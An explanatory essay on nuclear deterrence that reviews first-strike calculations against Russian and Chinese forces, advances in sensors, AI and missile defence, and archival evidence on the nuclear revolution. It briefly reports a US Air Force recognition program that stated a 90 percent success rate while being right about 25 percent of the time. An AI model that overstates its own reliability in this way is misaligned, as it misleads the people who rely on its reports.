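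The critics whose letters appeared with the reply mostly accepted the calculations but rejected the scenario. James Wirtz, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that a president would not have a motive and an opportunity for a first strike at the same time. Russia might be vulnerable in calm times, when no president would have a reason to start a nuclear war. A severe crisis might give a president a reason, but by then Russia would have sent submarines to sea and dispersed some of its mobile missiles.

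Lieber and Press replied that great powers do not normally leave their forces open to surprise attack, and that Russia, which Germany had invaded without warning in 1941, was especially unlikely to do so. They also doubted that dispersal would protect Russia for long. Its submarine crews rarely went on patrol and were losing the skills needed to evade American trackers, and the United States was working on better ways to find submarines and mobile missiles. Even going on alert would not have protected China, because it did not yet have enough mobile missiles that could reach American cities.

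Their reply gives good reasons for Russia and China to worry, but it does little to show that a president could use the opportunity. Wirtz's objection fails only if a crisis develops faster than Russia can react, or if Washington attacks without a crisis.

Wirtz also objected to the assumption about warning, which he thought gave the United States a successful first strike before the analysis began. If Russia had the same advantages, he wrote, the model would show Russian primacy, with only the American submarines at sea surviving. Lieber and Press pointed out that they had tested lower accuracy and reliability rather than assuming perfect weapons. But those tests do not measure the effect of warning, and the Southland example suggests that warning matters more. If Russian officers had detected the attack and Putin had believed them, most of the targets would have been empty.

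He also objected that an attack on Russia would use up almost the whole American arsenal and leave the United States weaker than some of the smaller nuclear powers. The numbers do not support this claim. Lieber and Press answered that the United States would still have more than 350 deployed warheads available immediately, and more than 1,000 within days.

The other two critics asked what nuclear primacy was good for. Jeffrey Lantis noted that the United States was overwhelmingly superior to Iraq, Iran and North Korea, yet none of them had given way. Lieber and Press thought it was too early to conclude that primacy was of no use. They argued that American superiority had forced Khrushchev to back down over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and over Cuba in 1962. Exchange models cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what Khrushchev and the American presidents believed.

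Tom Sauer expected neither Russia nor China to react much. He thought both saw the United States as content with its position, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons reassured them. He attributed American superiority to officials who had protected their programmes after the Cold War, and to a Clinton administration that would not overrule them, rather than to a strategy. Lieber and Press replied that countries break taboos when they are frightened, as the United States did with torture after the September 2001 attacks. They also cited Putin's promise to spend more on defence in response to American nuclear improvements.

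Sauer was wrong about the reaction. In 2018 Russia presented its new weapons for evading defences, and in 2020 China began building its silo fields, although neither government acted only out of fear of a first strike. Blair and Chen (2006) had warned that primacy was a "double-edged sword" that might both bring advantages and invite disaster.

### Russia since 2006

Lieber and Press expected the balance to keep moving in favour of the United States. With Russia it has mostly moved the other way.

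Their attack used 2,890 warheads, and the United States now deploys about 1,770, or a little more than two for each of the 799 targets. In the Southland example, going from four warheads per silo to two raises the number of surviving silos from about one to 18. Washington could add warheads from its reserve, but this would take time and might alert Russia, ending the surprise. Russia may have fewer launchers to hit than in 2006, which would partly offset the smaller number of U.S. warheads.

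About 1,260 of Russia's deployed warheads are for submarines and mobile land missiles, according to estimates Kristensen and his colleagues published in 2026. If only a tenth of them were hidden on an ordinary day, Russia would keep about 126 warheads even after an attack that destroyed every silo. Russian doctrine also allows a launch on warning of an attack. The 2006 scenario might still come close to working on a day when every Russian submarine was in port, every missile truck was in its garrison and the warning system failed, but American planners would have to identify such a day correctly.

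When Lieber and Press restated their case in 2016, they said their main message was not about the balance between the United States and Russia. Their examples of rivalries unlike the Cold War were those of the United States with China and North Korea, and a possible future one between Israel and Iran. They also conceded that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy with enough time and motivation, and Russia had both.

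American weapons have also continued to improve. In 2017 Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol concluded that a new fuze, the component that sets off a warhead, had increased the killing power of American ballistic missiles "by a factor of roughly three" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2017). The US Navy had fitted the fuze to the W76, its most numerous submarine warhead. According to Kristensen (2017), in *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, only about 20 percent of American submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets such as silos a decade earlier, but by 2017 all of them could.

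The government agency that maintains the W76 warheads denied that refurbishing them added new military capabilities. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) contrasts that denial with Pentagon budget documents, which credit the new fuze with "an efficient hard target kill capability". In 1997, George Nanos explained in a submarine journal that the old fuze limited the W76 to urban and industrial targets, and that a new one would change this. The denial is accurate only in the sense that the warhead's explosive power stayed the same.

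Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol wrote that the new fuze was what one would expect from a country planning to win a nuclear war with a surprise attack. It is also what one would expect from a country whose presidents had asked for counterforce weapons since the 1970s, as Obama did in 2013. Russian planners cannot tell which explanation is right, but they can expect to lose most of their silos if they wait for an attack to land, so the fuze gives them another reason to launch on warning. It does not help the United States find submarines or truck-mounted missiles, so it has made Russia's silos more vulnerable without making Russian retaliation much less likely.

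### Counting China's survivors

China's force was much smaller, and a first strike against it looked much more feasible. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who examined whether the United States should reject MAD with China, counted about 45 Chinese missiles that could reach American cities, including about 20 DF-5As in silos and about 25 DF-31As on trucks.

They estimated the results of an American attack on the silos, assuming that US intelligence had found all of them:

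- there was a 55 to 95 percent chance that no missile would survive;
- there was at least a 90 percent chance that no more than one would survive;
- it was virtually certain that no more than two would survive.

If the United States could detect failed missiles and replace them quickly, the chance of destroying every silo missile rose to at least 90 percent. Such an attack needed only a small part of the American force.

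A 55 to 95 percent chance of complete success is very good for a military operation but poor for a decision about nuclear war, because it leaves a 5 to 45 percent chance that at least one missile survives. Some of the DF-5A missiles carried warheads of four to five megatons. In the game-theory example, a 1 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter.

The trucks were harder to assess because their survival depended mostly on how China used them. In peacetime China kept them in garrisons and stored the warheads elsewhere, so an early American attack could have destroyed most of the trucks or blocked the roads and railways needed to deliver the warheads. Once the missiles were in the field with their warheads, the United States would have to find them. Glaser and Fetter estimated that 25 weapons might destroy all 25 missiles if American sensors located them while they were parked, but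 that it would take 100 to 300 weapons if the trucks were moving along known roads.

Past attempts to find mobile missiles had gone badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties over six weeks in search of Iraq's 30 or so mobile Scud launchers, without one confirmed kill. Iraq fired 88 missiles in the meantime. Glaser and Fetter noted that China's DF-31A would be an easier target, because it weighs ten times as much as a Scud and travels with a convoy, and because a nuclear weapon does not need such a precise location. They still judged that China could keep its missiles hidden if it dispersed them early and trained its crews to launch from unprepared sites. Better satellites and automated searching have made hiding harder since then.

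They gave China's submarines little chance because they were as noisy as Soviet ones of the 1970s and had to sail for almost two weeks to bring the American mainland within range. They suggested that a longer-range missile could partly solve the problem by letting the submarines stay in defended waters near home. China has since deployed such a missile, the JL-3.

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled a Soviet strike on China's force in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. He concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. His earlier paper, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, described this standard as first-strike uncertainty, meaning that the enemy must never feel confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely. He added that the uncertainty must be high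 enough to deter.

Wu found that China could not be sure of retaliating, while Glaser and Fetter found that the United States could not be sure of preventing it. These findings are compatible, and the two analyses largely agree. Suppose each of 25 trucks has a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack. On average only two or three would survive, but the chance that at least one does is 93 percent if each truck's survival is independent of the others. If they all depend on a single secret, such as the location of a tunnel, they will either all survive or all be destroyed, and the chance is only 10 percent. Neither China nor the United States could know which of these situations applied.

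China's nuclear force is now much larger than the one in those studies. Glaser and Fetter expected slightly more than 100 Chinese intercontinental missiles by 2030, but Kristensen and colleagues already count about 475 launchers. Most of the new launchers are silos, however, which were the least likely to survive in the earlier calculations.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* models an American attack with submarine-launched warheads on China's silos, including those in the new fields. It concludes that China should not expect any of its silos to survive such an attack today. Even if China fills the new fields with armed missiles over the next decade, CSIS expects no more than two or three of its intercontinental missiles to survive.

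That estimate assumes that American weapons are highly reliable. If two warheads were aimed at each of 320 silos, leaving only two or three intact would require each warhead to succeed about 91 percent of the time, after accounting for failures at launch and in flight. At the 75 percent rate in the Southland example, about 20 silos would survive. A president who relied on the higher rate would risk 17 or 18 more nuclear explosions in retaliation if the lower rate proved correct.

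The CSIS figures also leave out the possibility that China launches its silo missiles on warning, in which case the attack would hit empty silos. American planners therefore have a fairly good chance of destroying those missiles if China does not launch them first, but they cannot ensure that it won't.

### How many survivors are too many

Nobody has shown how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack. Sauer argued that one accurate and invulnerable nuclear weapon is enough, since he could hardly imagine an American interest worth the loss of a major city. McGeorge Bundy took a similar view in 1969, writing that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one city would be a catastrophic blunder and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". Wirtz agreed that even a small chance of retaliation would stop almost anyone, and wrote that a president who relied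 on the 2006 assumptions would need "nerves of steel or brains of lead".

Lieber and Press replied that leaders have often taken greater risks. Germany lost more than two million people in the First World War after choosing to invade France, and Japan attacked a much richer United States in 1941. In the 1950s, American strategy called for an enormous nuclear attack on the whole communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe looked imminent. Officials thought the United States would probably escape retaliation but were never certain. They changed the plan only when they expected that enough Soviet weapons would survive to destroy several American cities.

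The examples from the world wars are weaker evidence than they look, because Germany's and Japan's leaders gambled on victory without knowing how destructive defeat would be. A president considering a nuclear strike knows fairly precisely what one surviving enemy missile would do within the hour. The plans of the 1950s are much better evidence. They show that responsible officials accepted some risk of losing a city, but only if they thought a major war was about to begin anyway. This fits the game theory, in which a chance of retaliation that deters a government in peacetime may not deter one that expects to lose by waiting.

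Glaser and Fetter explain why people often disagree about the numbers. Deterrence depends on a leader comparing an attack with leaving things alone, and the prospect of losing one city is probably enough to prevent the attack. Damage limitation matters when a leader thinks the other side may be about to launch. Waiting then risks a full attack, while striking first means certain retaliation with whatever weapons the enemy has left. A leader who would never risk ten cities to gain something might sacrifice them to avoid losing a hundred.

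They mention an official American claim from 1968 that the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if the United States could cut its own deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. They think this was probably wrong, since they could not name anything a president would do if it meant 10 million American deaths but not if it meant 120 million. But fewer deaths would obviously be better once a war had started.

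For damage limitation they proposed a range of thresholds. The low end is ten medium-sized warheads hitting ten cities. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of national output. The high end is McNamara's standard, the death of about 20 percent of the population.

McNamara's analysts overstated the number of weapons that standard requires because they counted mainly blast damage. Large nuclear weapons also start fires over a wider area than the blast destroys, and the fires can merge into a firestorm. Later calculations that included fire found that 70 one-megaton warheads could kill 20 percent of the Soviet population, where McNamara's officials had assumed it would take 200. Forty could kill the same share of the U.S. population. Even these calculations leave out the collapse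 of power, communications, ports and medical care.

Two or three surviving Chinese weapons would fall below this range. If about 20 silo missiles survived, each with one warhead of 200 to 300 kilotons, they would exceed the ten-city level but fall well short of McNamara's. A standard conversion, which allows for the energy a large explosion wastes near its centre, makes 20 such warheads roughly equal to eight of one megaton. Russia's 126 hidden warheads would be far above the ten-city level, even after heavy losses to failures and defences.

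Glaser and Fetter concluded that the United States should stop trying to limit damage from China, mainly because the capability would be worth little even if it worked for a time. They thought American and allied conventional forces could defeat a large Chinese attack without it, and that pursuing it would push China to build more nuclear weapons and to use them sooner. The conventional balance has become less favorable since 2016, which weakens their argument a little, but China's nuclear expansion has strengthened it much more by making damage limitation harder.

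### Harm without retaliation

An attacker might suffer even if the other side did not retaliate. Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires, and their black smoke could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. There it could spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Temperatures and rainfall would fall and harvests would shrink, including in countries that had not been bombed. Researchers call the severe form of this cooling nuclear winter.

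Glaser and Fetter cite studies of a regional nuclear war in South Asia that projected maize and soybean losses in the American Midwest and a decade of smaller harvests in China. According to this research, they write, reduced crop yields would put a billion people worldwide at risk of starvation. India and Pakistan have much smaller arsenals than Russia or the United States, so a few hundred warheads might be enough to harm an attacker badly if they set cities on fire.

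A first strike on missile forces would not target cities, and most silos are in thinly populated areas with much less to burn. The amount of smoke would depend on the other targets, since submarine ports, air bases and command posts are often near towns. Wirtz cites an older estimate that an attack with 4,108 warheads on Soviet strategic forces would kill or injure 25 to 54 million people, which suggests that many people lived near the targets. Lieber and Press argue that accurate low-yield weapons could now destroy many targets with almost no radioactive fallout. But warheads that explode high enough to avoid fallout can still start fires, so such an attack might produce a lot of smoke.

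At the request of Congress, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed the research in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report follows the chain of effects from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, harvests and the economy. It found large uncertainties, including how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise, and called for better data and systematic comparisons of models. A president therefore could not learn from it whether an unanswered first strike would ruin American agriculture.

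Even a small risk of nuclear winter can outweigh the gain from a first strike. Suppose Northland would gain 10 from destroying all of Southland's missiles, and there is no chance of retaliation. If its scientists think there is a 10 percent chance that smoke will wreck Northland's harvests, a loss of 200, the expected loss is 20 and the attack is not worth making. If they put the chance at 2 percent, the expected loss is 4 and the attack is worth making. The risk also deters only a leader who believes the scientists. McNamara's analysts did not count even the fires on the ground, so the possibility of nuclear winter is a poor substitute for submarines that an enemy cannot find.

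## Do new sensors, AI and missile defences undermine retaliation?

Most of the missiles that survived in the first-strike calculations were on trucks or submarines, and the attacker missed them because it did not know where they were. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that this protection is wearing away. Countries have protected their missiles by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press think that more accurate weapons can increasingly destroy hardened missiles, that remote sensing can increasingly find hidden ones, and that arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer to hit.

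### Accuracy against concrete

The claim about accuracy is easier to establish. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their article, Lieber and Press estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today.

According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023), the best American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s typically missed by 183 metres. Better guidance cut the miss to between 90 and 120 metres, and the new fuze helps about as much as a further cut to 60 would. Because a warhead's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, halving the miss distance lets planners destroy the same silo with an eighth of the power, and halving it twice reduces the power needed to a sixty-fourth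 of the original.

More accurate missiles could carry weaker warheads, which would kill fewer people and might make an attack easier to order. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that an attack on American silos with today's warheads might kill one to seven million people, mostly through fallout. They think quantum navigation, which measures a missile's movement with highly sensitive atomic instruments, might one day bring warheads within a few metres of the target. Warheads of less than a kiloton would then be enough to destroy the silos, and the death toll might fall to between 10,000 and 40,000. Destroying bomber bases and buried command posts would still require large warheads, so a full attack on American nuclear forces would still kill several million people.

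Press expects that an attacker will soon be able to do most of this work with conventional weapons. In 2016 he and Lieber were more cautious, pointing out that the most powerful conventional bombs explode with the force of three to five tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon, so a conventional bomb has to hit a silo directly to destroy it. If Press is right, nuclear treaties will reduce the number of targets without limiting the conventional weapons that can hit them. This is one reason he and Lieber think further nuclear cuts could be dangerous.

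### Finding a missile truck

Accuracy does not help against a missile whose position is unknown. An attacker has to find a missile truck, recognise it, track it and hit it before it moves too far.

The American company Planet has 21 satellites that together can photograph the same place about six times a day. In the four hours between passes, a truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can cover 120 kilometres. Planet hopes to reach 30 passes a day, which would cut the gap to 48 minutes and the distance to 24 kilometres. But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran say land areas have both about 30 percent of the time. They checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once less than 1 percent of the time.

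Radar satellites can produce images at night and through cloud, but they used to be extremely expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and would produce images of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground as a large one, so matching the 2007 design would take about 2,100 of them, at a cost of $10 billion to $21 billion before launch. Covering an area 75 percent of the time would take about four times as many. SpaceX already had more than 5,800 communication satellites in orbit in April 2024, so a rich country could build a radar network of this size. Gaps in coverage are therefore poor long-term protection for missile trucks.

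Disguise may protect mobile missiles better. In the 1980s Soviet engineers worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle disguised as an ordinary lorry, among hundreds of thousands of real ones. Crews can also use camouflage, decoys and radio silence. Tunnels hide launchers from satellites, although an attacker can still watch the entrances.

Disguising missile trucks works because ordinary vehicles are common. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program which mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a missile truck could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. If the enemy had 100 trucks, there would be about 10,000 false targets, more than five times the number of warheads the United States deploys.

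The main reason to expect AI to help is that it can combine data from several kinds of sensor, known as data fusion. If a second sensor wrongly confirms only one in 100 of those false targets, the attacker is left with about one false target for each real one, which is manageable. This assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a good decoy is designed to fool both.

Software can also overstate its own reliability. The US Air Force trained a program to recognise a missile from one angle and then tested it from another. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a 90 percent success rate. The test became public in 2021 and AI has improved enormously since, so it is weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting problem is that a country can hide its best decoys in peacetime, so an attacker cannot find out whether its software can handle them until the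 war has begun.

The warheads then take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and they cannot change course after about the first ten minutes. If a truck carrying a missile can leave the road, covering everywhere it could have gone takes at least several dozen warheads. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new coordinates in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

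Press thinks objections like these judge each new sensor on its own and in its earliest version, while the American military spends years learning an enemy's routes and habits, and practises by following its patrols. This is a good point about peacetime, but crews that expect to be followed can behave differently in a war. Satellites may matter most before the trucks leave their garrisons. Fetter and Sankaran worry that a government which thinks war is close, and sees the other side preparing to disperse its trucks, might attack before they leave.

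### Searching the sea

Radar and light travel only a short way through seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater, and growing ship traffic is making the oceans noisier. People who expect the oceans to become "transparent" mostly base that view on other ways of detecting submarines.

One proposed way to find submarines is to look for the waves they make on the sea surface. A fast submarine close to the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

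Another way to find a submarine is to detect the magnetism of its steel hull. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Present sensors can detect a well-protected submarine at a few hundred metres. Quantum sensors might extend that to a few kilometres and, at the limits of physics, perhaps ten, though the Earth's field fluctuates by far more than a submarine's signal at those distances.

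American missile submarines can strike Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean. Fetter and Sankaran calculated that, even if the sensors did work at 5 kilometres, an enemy would need about 10,000 drones in the air at all times, or 100,000 underwater vehicles, to scan that area once a day. The submarines could also release hundreds of magnetic decoys.

The same calculation is less favourable to China. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, and around 120 drones could scan it once a day. They would have to fly within reach of Chinese fighters and warships, so the safety of China's submarines there depends more on its ability to defend those waters than on the size of the sea. Submarines that leave for the open ocean have to pass through straits, where an enemy can concentrate its sensors.

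Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for extending their argument to American missile submarines. The ocean calculation supports their objection. Lieber and Press have better evidence about other countries' submarines. The US Navy at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and Moscow often did not know how poorly its submarines were avoiding detection. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly", meaning that a country's safest weapons can become its most vulnerable without any sign of the change.

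That is a good argument against relying on submarines alone. But Tom Stefanick, who studied the likely measures and countermeasures, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. This seems right for American submarines, but the case for China's is much weaker.

### Could a lead in AI end MAD?

A country could escape retaliation by destroying all of a rival's weapons, cutting the rival's leaders off from them, or intercepting whatever the rival fired. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment think AI might help with each of these but doubt it would help enough, because rivals would respond with jamming, decoys and quieter submarines. They also ask whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. They addressed the subject in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?"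 (Foreign Affairs, 2025) and explained their reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Pimpale is more worried, pointing out that a successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours, leaving the victim at the attacker's mercy. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a similar fear from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that progress towards superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. It contrasts them with Edward Geist, who thinks AI may help deception more than detection and calls it a "fog of war machine".

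Much of this disagreement is about how quickly one country could gain an advantage. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes hiders and hunters as evolving together, and if that continues, neither side is likely to stay ahead for long. Winter-Levy does not rule out a breakthrough that gives one country a brief advantage. New satellites, drones and missiles would take years to build, and rivals could see the work under way. A country might improve its software for analysing existing data within months, without rivals seeing any change. A sudden gain from AI is therefore most likely to come in finding and recognising targets. The attacker would still need enough weapons to hit those targets and would have to trust a system it had never used in a war.

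### Getting the order through

Retaliation is impossible if nobody can order the surviving missiles to launch. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Pentagon discovered in the 1990s that outsiders could have used an electronic back door to send launch orders to its missile submarines. It has since identified serious weaknesses in newer weapons, including the next generation of submarines and land-based missiles. Russian and Chinese systems may well have similar flaws.

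But an attacker cannot easily test a cyber weapon against an enemy's nuclear command in peacetime, so it would not know whether the weapon would work. Just before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, hoping to disrupt Ukrainian military command. Ukraine's forces defended themselves effectively anyway. Hackers have since attacked satellite systems more than 100 times in that war, but never with the same sophistication, which suggests that such attacks work best once and by surprise. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyber weapons would lead a government to strike first, though a government that had already decided to strike might use them to reduce the retaliation.

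Cheap satellites could make nuclear command more secure. If 30,000 communication satellites were in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth, and their owner could launch replacements faster than an enemy could destroy the whole fleet. The United States now relies on a few large satellites to send nuclear orders, and Russia or China could attack those much more easily.

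Fear of a cyberattack may do more harm than the attack itself. During a crisis, a government that found foreign hackers in its command network could not easily tell whether they were spying or preparing an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) warn in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that governments which think their command systems are vulnerable may cut the number of steps needed to launch a counterattack. That would give them fewer chances to catch a mistake.

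AI could also cause problems inside a country's own command system. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may trust an algorithm's menu of options over their own judgement. Foreign Affairs has published an argument for keeping humans in control of early warning until engineers can prevent AI systems from inventing facts or mistaking false signals for real ones. Nobody has shown that AI has caused a nuclear alarm.

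The warning system in the game-theory example shows one way software might mislead a leader. The system detected 99 percent of real attacks, but about half of its alarms in a severe crisis were false. If software described such an alarm as "99 percent reliable", a leader could easily think there was a 99 percent chance that missiles were on their way. A human adviser could make the same mistake, but an officer who had seen many false alarms would be more likely to catch it.

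### A thin shield after a first strike

Russia worries about American interceptors mainly because of what they could do after a first strike. Suppose a country has 40 interceptors, each with a 60 percent chance of destroying its target, and fires two at every warhead it engages. Each targeted warhead has an 84 percent chance of being stopped. Against an attack by 1,600 warheads, the interceptors can engage 20 and stop about 17, so nearly 1,600 arrive. If the country has first destroyed all but 20 of the enemy's warheads, the interceptors still stop about 17, and about three arrive.

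Press describes defences that "mop up" the few survivors. He thinks these defences are improving quickly because new naval radars are about 35 times more sensitive, which lets a few ships defend a much larger area. Better radar also lets the defender fire one interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire another only if it missed. In the example, that would stop the same 17 warheads with about 28 interceptors instead of 40.

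The attacker could still not expect to escape retaliation. The chance of stopping all 20 warheads is about 3 percent, and the enemy can make it much smaller by adding light decoys, which travel alongside the warheads in space because there is no air to slow them down. If each surviving warhead came with nine decoys that the defender could not tell from it, the shield would engage 20 of 200 objects. On average, only two of those would be warheads, so about 18 warheads would arrive.

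Hypersonic gliders don't need decoys to evade the main American interceptors because they fly too low. Those interceptors work only above about 100 kilometres, while a glider spends most of its flight at 40 to 50. Short-range interceptors might hit a glider near its target, but each protects only a small area. Fetter and Sankaran therefore think gliders should make retaliation more certain and reduce the pressure to build more warheads.

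They also find that gliders could leave a US president less time to decide whether to launch land-based missiles. The United States requires both satellites and ground radars to confirm an attack before it launches these missiles, and radars detect a low-flying glider later than a normal warhead. In their example of a Russian attack on a base in North Dakota, the president would have about 2 minutes to decide after radar confirmation instead of 14. This would matter only if Russia or China had hundreds of long-range gliders, far more than Russia has deployed. Washington could also accept confirmation from two different kinds of satellite instead of requiring radar.

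### Golden Dome

Trump announced Golden Dome in May 2025 as a national missile shield with several layers. His order that January had called for interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during the few minutes when their engines are burning, before they release any decoys. Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that nobody had proposed a workable way to do this against missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. Cheaper launches have improved the economics since then, but at any moment most of the interceptors would be over other parts of the world.

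The publicly stated purpose of Golden Dome has narrowed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the system is supposed to stop rogue attacks and attempts to kill American leaders. Protecting those leaders would make American retaliation more certain without weakening any other country's ability to retaliate. But Russian and Chinese planners still have to consider that the same interceptors could shoot down the missiles that survived an American first strike.

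The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates nearly $1.2 trillion for a similar system, though the two figures are not directly comparable (Bureaucracy Times, *The Pentagon Says Golden Dome Costs $185 Billion*, 2026). Critics also doubt that Golden Dome would work (Bowlus, *Is Trump's Golden Dome Missile Defense System a Pipe Dream?*, 2026).

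Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. In August 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it had committed 90 percent of its funding (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). That month he also appealed to Congress for more (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). In November a Republican-led committee's draft bill sharply reduced the programme's request for about $17 billion. The committee thought that relying on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget bills by simple majority, "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*,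 2026).

Golden Dome therefore does not yet threaten anyone's retaliation, though Russia and China will plan for what it might become.

### How sure must an attacker be?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying the other side's entire nuclear arsenal. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, they note, so an attacker that missed one could not win in any meaningful sense. Even a 95 percent chance of destroying each of eight submarines would give only a 66 percent chance of destroying all eight. No government in a dispute over a province or trade would accept a one in three risk of losing many of its cities.

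Press objects that deterrence must also work in the worst conditions, including against a desperate or enraged leader. Both arguments are sound, because each fits one of the two decisions that Glaser and Fetter distinguished. A government that wants to gain something from a first strike needs near certainty of success, but one that thinks nuclear war is coming anyway might settle for destroying seven submarines out of eight.

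Partial success also affects the country that fears an attack, and the evidence for this effect is better. Press observes that nearly all nuclear powers have refused to rely on a small chance of retaliation, at least for their own forces. China was the exception for decades, and its leaders began their build-up without proof that an American first strike would work. Geist may be right that AI favours deception, but this may not reassure China's leaders, because, as Press notes, even sceptics about AI admit that the people who operate nuclear forces will feel less sure of their safety.

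For a government in that position, Press recommends a mix of hardened and mobile weapons, so that no single breakthrough threatens all of them. He thinks this can work without launch on warning or a large build-up. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* says countries may use the new technologies to restore the balance, though it is not yet clear how. But submarines and missile trucks take years to build and their crews take years to train, while a country with working radars can adopt launch on warning almost at once.

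## What archives and statistics show about nuclear weapons and conflict

If fear of retaliation restrains governments, it should have affected how they behaved during the Cold War. Historians can now read many of the papers that American officials wrote in the 1970s, along with some Soviet ones, and political scientists have counted the wars and crises. These scholars mostly agree that nuclear powers have rarely fought each other, but they disagree about why and about whether MAD changed much else.

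### The nuclear revolution

In the 1980s, the American political scientist Robert Jervis developed the most influential optimistic account of nuclear deterrence. He argued that nuclear weapons had revolutionised world politics because winning a war no longer made a country safe. Before 1945, a country could protect its cities by defeating the enemy's army. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, the loser can still destroy the winner.

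*Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay about four books that challenge this theory, sets out how countries with secure arsenals should then behave:

- They have no reason to race for more or better weapons, because superiority cannot bring victory.
- They need not attack a rising rival early, because the rival cannot turn its growth into a winning war.
- They can worry less about allies and strategic territory.
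- They can reach agreements more easily, because it does little harm if the other side gains slightly more.
- They rarely start crises, because the country defending what it already has usually cares more, and challengers learn this.

During the Cold War, the superpowers instead built tens of thousands of warheads, competed for allies on every continent and came close to war over Berlin and Cuba. Jervis knew this, and in 1984 he published *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. Brendan Green, a critic of the theory, points out that it began as a set of ideas for changing American policy. That makes it hard to test, because continued rivalry is strong evidence against a prediction of how governments will behave but weak evidence against advice on how they should.

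### Why the rivalry went on

The United States is the hardest case for the theory. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *New Nuclear Age Beyond Deterrence*, few countries have needed nuclear weapons less to prevent an invasion, yet no other has been as determined to build large numbers of them and plan for their aggressive use.

Jervis's supporters tend to blame the arms competition on muddled thinking or the self-interest of the armed services. The critics think officials had sound reasons to compete, because retaliation was less secure than the theory assumed. Green and Austin Long made the archival case for this view in two articles. "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines with seabed microphones and quiet attack submarines, and later worked on finding mobile missiles on land. It concludes that these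 Soviet forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017) uses Soviet evidence to show that leaders in Moscow worried about the nuclear balance and doubted that they could keep a secure second strike indefinitely. Soviet alarm over the simulated first strike of 1972 and Moscow's decision to build Perimeter both fit this account.

Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) uses declassified papers from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to explain why Washington kept competing after it had supposedly reached a nuclear stalemate. His explanation combines technology, military operations and domestic politics. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Lieber and Press argue that countries struggle to reach and maintain a stalemate, and still have trouble deterring attacks once they have one.

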